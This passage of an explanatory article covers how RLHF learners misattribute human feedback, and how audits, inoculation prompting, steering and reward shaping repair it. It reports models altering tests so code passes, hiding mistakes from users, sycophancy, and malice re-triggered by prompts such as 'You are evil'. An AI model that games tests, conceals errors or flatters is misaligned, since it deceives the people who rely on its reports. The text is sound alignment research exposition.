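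The 32 features predicted people's choices less well than a full reward model, scoring 0.672 against 0.766 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so the audit missed some of what influenced those choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. This kind of audit therefore probably couldn't distinguish a sound code repair from an altered test.

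*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) summarises preference data as a short list of written principles, which are easier to read than features. In their own comparison, Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method as with *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The written principles missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

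Developers can also build a reward model that is easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward as a weighted sum of features, so a developer can see which features produced a score and change their weights. Changing one weight has no effect on answers where that feature is inactive. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several scorers that specialise in different kinds of prompt. In one test, making the scorers specialise more clearly reduced accuracy from about 73% to 70%.

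### Explaining a concept away

Once developers find an unwanted concept, they need to stop the policy from learning it while keeping the rest of the feedback. Bhalla and colleagues start from the exact solution to the usual RLHF objective, where β again sets the size of the penalty for drifting:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The trained policy π* multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This is called an *exponential tilt*. If the reward is a sum of contributions from different concepts, each contribution becomes a separate factor.

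Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a plain answer or one that mentions goblins, and β is 1. Both answers earn 1 point for being playful, and the goblin answer accidentally earns 2 more. After training, the goblin answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the plain one, so the chatbot gives it 88% of the time. Without those 2 extra points, that would return to 50%.

In probability, *explaining away* means that finding one cause of an observation makes other possible causes less likely. A wet lawn suggests rain, but less so once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Similarly, if something else in training already accounts for the goblins in preferred answers, those answers give the policy less evidence that people like goblins.

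In DPO, this can take the form of an extra term in the loss:

loss = −log σ(β · Δ + λ · Δᵤ)

Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. Δᵤ is how strongly the unwanted concept alone favours the preferred answer, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. At the start of training, Δ is 0, and an ordinary pair pushes on the policy with a strength of 0.5. If λ · Δᵤ is 2 because only the preferred answer has goblins, the push drops to 0.12. If only the rejected answer has them, the push rises to 0.88. The policy therefore learns less from pairs where goblins could explain the preference and more from pairs where people chose the answer without them.

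### Four ways to make the repair

Bhalla and colleagues tested four repairs by planting five traits in the training data: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the example answers that the model first learned to imitate, then replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs whose preferred answer had the trait. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to standard test questions. They applied the repairs only to the preference stage.

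All four repairs could reduce the planted traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew what they had planted and had very accurate detectors for it. They also tried the repairs on problems that Dolci itself had caused, with less consistent results.

*Data filtering* removes the words, passages or pairs that carry the concept. In the planted-trait test, Bhalla and colleagues removed individual words. This was less reliable than the other repairs for broad traits such as formality, probably because deleting a few words doesn't make a formal answer informal. Filtering worked better on formatting, where the unwanted bold type or emoji is in a particular place.

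Filtering also misses anything the model learned from other data. Bhalla and colleagues removed the questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the data from the earlier imitation stage.

*Inoculation prompting* means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving out that request when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give an example close to the altered tax test. To keep a model from learning to cheat on tests, they changed the training prompts to request code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs. Because the prompts ask for the cheating, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much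 loss of the desired skills.

Wichers and colleagues also found that an instruction works better if it strongly produces the behaviour before training. In the goblin example, 88% of preferred answers mention goblins. If the instruction makes the untrained model mention them 88% of the time, training doesn't need to increase the rate. If the instruction gets the rate only to 70%, the odds are still too low by a factor of about 3.2, and training raises them by that factor. The increase remains when the instruction is removed, so the chatbot mentions goblins about 76% of the time instead of 50%.

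The behaviour can return under other instructions. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. During training they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards the models behaved well with no instruction or with an ordinary one, but "You are evil" made them malicious again. So did instructions about writing code, to some degree, including "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar failures in GPT-4.1 under several instructions, some of them harmless. A developer who uses this repair should test the model with many different instructions, especially ones that resemble the training data.

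On Dolci's problem with unsafe requests, Bhalla and colleagues couldn't get consistent improvements from inoculation prompting, and often got none.

*Activation steering* makes a similar change inside the model. The researchers average the activations for answers with a trait, subtract the average for answers without it, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations during training. This makes the trait more likely while the steering is applied, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

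Steering also worked on the planted traits but was harder to apply to refusals. Bhalla and colleagues first steered the model towards refusing while it trained on the preferred answers, many of which complied with harmful requests. After training, the same steering had less effect, and they suggest that the model had learned to work around it. They got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, which contained the refusals. Because the steering then accounted for the refusals, training put less pressure on the model to stop refusing.

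*Reward shaping* subtracts a score for the unwanted concept:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept. In the goblin example, a λ · s of 2 for goblin answers cancels the accidental reward exactly. In models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, this repair was the only one that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. A larger λ can also make a model safer than it was before, while filtering out every bad example only stops it from getting worse.

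However, when Bhalla and colleagues used shaping to make a model more playful, its scores on ability tests fell roughly in proportion to λ. Shaping also did little to reduce sycophancy in general. The model was already sycophantic before it saw any preference data, and raising λ only brought it back to about that level before its abilities began to decline.

### Concepts that come as a group

The calculation behind all four repairs assumes that concepts contribute to the reward independently. Bhalla and colleagues tested cases where they don't by trying to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold type, tables, emojis, dashes or horizontal lines. Targeting one usually reduced the others too. Some detectors meant to find bold type seem to have detected heavy formatting in general. Repairs that used sparse-autoencoder features were more specific but reduced formatting less overall,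 perhaps because the autoencoder had split bold type into several features and the repair covered only some of them.

Here the related habits decreased together, but in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment a penalty on length made answers more confident. Developers have to measure related properties after any repair because it could weaken or strengthen them.

Behaviours tied to one kind of prompt were the hardest to change. The best repair reduced flattery about physics, fan fiction, benchmark recognition and invented links on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Flattery about physics overlaps with general flattery and ordinary politeness, and the data contain few examples that separate them.

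### Collecting reasons along with choices

Preventing a misattribution while collecting feedback is often easier than correcting it later. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two things they prefer and which features mattered. The learner treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then makes new comparisons by swapping those features and keeping the person's preference the same.

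When every correct answer is also warm, the learner has no comparison that separates correctness from warmth. Swapping the warmth between answers can supply one. Suppose a rater prefers a correct, warm answer to a wrong, cold one and says that correctness mattered. The learner adds a second comparison, in which a correct, cold answer beats a wrong, warm one. From both comparisons, it can learn to credit correctness instead of warmth.

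Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people who compared mushrooms that had six features, such as colour and smell. Twelve gave only preferences between mushrooms, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve did both and described which features mattered. The learner needed the fewest comparisons with the third group, and this advantage was largest when only one feature affected the reward. Compared with the first group, the third group didn't find the task significantly harder or slower, but the second group did. With twelve people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in effort.

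The participants' reasons were also unusually trustworthy, because the researchers had told them how to calculate each mushroom's value. Outside such a task, a mistaken reason could do more harm than no reason. If someone names one feature out of six, the learner can create up to 31 new comparisons by swapping combinations of the other five, and all of them depend on that one statement. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping features is also harder with text, because removing the toxicity from an answer changes much else about it.

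Written explanations give a rougher check. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 annotators' explanations with the features their audit had found in the same pairs. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The explanations therefore contain information, but an active feature is only a difference between the two answers. A match shows that the annotator named a real difference, not that this difference decided the choice. Wu's participants also named real details when they justified answers they had rejected. A better check would test whether people's stated reasons predict their later choices between answers that separate the possible reasons.

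Annotators can also mark the part of an answer they are reacting to. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people highlight faulty passages and label the kind of fault in each, then trained separate reward models for different kinds. The highlight identifies which passage the feedback is about, and the label narrows down what was wrong with it, though annotators can still choose the wrong label.

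Before paying for any judgements, developers can check whether the answers differ in the ways they want to learn about. If the two answers in every pair are alike on some property, votes can't show what people think of it. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets that gave annotators the same instructions. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In the other, a single model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in substance.

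They also tested choosing comparisons for particular annotators. About 18% of annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the majority. Learning this preference separately for each person improved predictions of their choices by up to 1.1 points with 16 conversations. When only a few conversations were available, picking those with the largest difference in layout helped more than picking at random. (Training raters to judge in the way an algorithm assumes can also help, but it tires them.)

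### From symptom to repair

The symptoms below can have other causes, so it makes sense to run the test before trying the repair.

| Symptom | Likely misattribution | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot repeats whatever it does just after a praised action | The learner credits the press to the wrong moment | Shift the feedback in time and see whether performance improves | Measure the trainer's delay, or spread credit over a wider window |
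| An agent goes back and forth without finishing | The learner treats praise as something to collect | Look for loops whose total reward is positive | Treat praise as a judgement of the action, or plan less far ahead |
| An assistant stops sending summaries that reveal its mistakes | The learner credits complaints to the latest message | Check what each complaint mentions, and shift reactions by one turn | Credit the message that caused the problem, and leave doubtful cases out |
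| Correcting one part of a movement spoils another | The learner credits a push to features the person changed by accident | Compare the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect | Update one feature at a time, or ask what the push was for |
| Tests pass but the program is wrong | The learner takes approval of the result as approval of the method | Run hidden tests and read the changes | Give feedback on the method, or use inoculation prompting and test under varied instructions |
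| Scores rise while answers grow longer, warmer or more repetitive | The reward model credits a spurious feature | Compare answers that differ only in that feature, and audit the preference data | Add separating pairs, or use filtering or reward shaping and check related features |
| One user's request changes answers to other people or other tasks | The learner applies the feedback too widely | Try similar requests where the feedback shouldn't apply | Store the scope with the feedback, and train the model to keep its old answers elsewhere |
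| An unwanted habit survives a repair to the preference data | The model learned the habit at an earlier stage | Measure the habit before preference training | Repair the earlier data as well |
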